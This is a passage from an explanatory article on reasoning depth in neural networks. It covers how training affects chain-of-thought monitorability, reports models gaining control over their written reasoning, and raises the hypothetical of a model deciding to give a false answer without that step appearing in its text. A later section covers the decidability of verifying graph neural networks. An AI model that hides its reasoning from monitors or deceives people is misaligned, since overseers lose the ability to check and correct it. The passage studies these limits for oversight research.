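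Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, did this at OpenAI. They found that models reason better without written steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. They describe both abilities as imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. The LessWrong user draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link with text prediction and calls on all leading laboratories to publish their figures.

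An architecture can also change how many steps fit into one pass. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny this but said the depth of the computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

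With such a cap, the depth is still fixed and the theorems still apply, so sufficiently long sequential calculations must still be done partly in text. The effect of doubling the depth depends on the task. If each step has to wait for the one before, twice the depth allows twice as many steps. In the cups example, however, going from 10 layers to 20 raises the limit from about a thousand moves to about a million.

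The theorems imply only that some information passes through the text, not that the text is readable or complete. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives examples in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its hidden reasoning switched off, had to decide whether most of 25 bits were ones. In one case, it listed the positions of the twelve ones and answered correctly. In another, the prompt told it to count bit by bit. It wrote that it could not provide the step-by-step count, but still answered correctly. For a task this short, the model apparently did not need the written steps.

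Whether a bound on depth helps with oversight depends on whether the reasoning people most want to see is long and sequential. Planning to break into a computer system over several days probably takes reasoning of that kind, but deciding to give a false answer may take only a few steps, and the bound gives no reason to expect those steps to appear in the text.

### Limits that make checking possible

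Someone who uses a graph neural network to detect fraud may want to know whether it could ever flag an account with no more than two partners. Testing cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many possible graphs. Benedikt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can settle it for some classes of network. They study whether a network gives a certain answer at some node of some graph, and whether it gives that answer at every node of some graph.

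Their positive results concern activation functions that are constant outside some range, such as the clipped ReLU. If the weights of such a network are rational, a formula with linear conditions on neighbour counts can describe it exactly, as mentioned earlier. The question about infinitely many graphs then becomes a question about whether a formula can be true. Suppose a network without a readout answers yes when these three conditions hold:

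#p − #q ≥ 1

#q ≥ 3

#p ≤ 3

The first two conditions imply that v has at least four p-neighbours, which contradicts the third, so the network never outputs yes, whatever the size of the graph. To find out whether an account with at most two partners can get a yes, the user adds the condition #all ≤ 2 to the formula and checks whether the new formula can be true.

When conditions refer to neighbours of neighbours, the algorithm has to repeat this reasoning at each level. Benedikt and colleagues prove that the task is PSPACE-complete for networks with clipped ReLU and no readout. This means that an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the size of the network, and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable with polynomial memory. All known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. Nunn and colleagues independently proved a very similar result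 in 2024 for networks with whole-number weights.

With ordinary ReLU, some of these questions become undecidable, so no algorithm answers them correctly for every network. The star graphs from the proof about even degree help to explain why. Take a root with two children, where one child has x leaves and the other has y. Like the centre of a star, each child can compute the square of its number of leaves, x² or y². A sum–ReLU network can pass both squares to the root and compute there

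clip( 1 − |x² − 2y² − 7| )

This is 1 if x² = 2y² + 7 and 0 otherwise. For example, x = 3 leaves and y = 1 leaf give 9 = 2 + 7, so the answer is yes. Additional threshold units can make the network answer no if the graph has the wrong shape. The network therefore answers yes on some graph exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers.

The same method works for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. To multiply x by y, the network uses a third child with x + y leaves, since (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy. Further children can hold intermediate results for higher powers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. So no algorithm can decide, for every sum–ReLU network, whether it ever outputs yes.

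This construction does not work for a clipped network, because its nodes cannot pass on arbitrarily large counts. A designer who chooses the clipped version gives up the queries that need such counts, but can check the network on all graphs. Not every limit brings this benefit, since Sum–ReLU networks cannot express whether a node's degree is even, yet are still too expressive for any general algorithm to check.

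The negative result rules out a single algorithm that works for all networks and all graph sizes. A particular ReLU network may still be easy to check, such as one whose output weights are all zero. If graphs have at most 20 nodes, a program could in principle try them all, although there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to place edges among 20 numbered nodes. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in 2023 that a related checking problem is decidable if node degrees have an upper limit.

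To apply the positive result to a deployed fraud detector, the user has to state the requirement as a property of the graph. "Never flags an account with at most two partners" is such a property, but "never flags an honest customer" is one only if the data record who is honest. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic with rational numbers. Software that rounds its sums may give a different answer when a value is close to the threshold, so the user needs a separate argument that rounding never changes the result.
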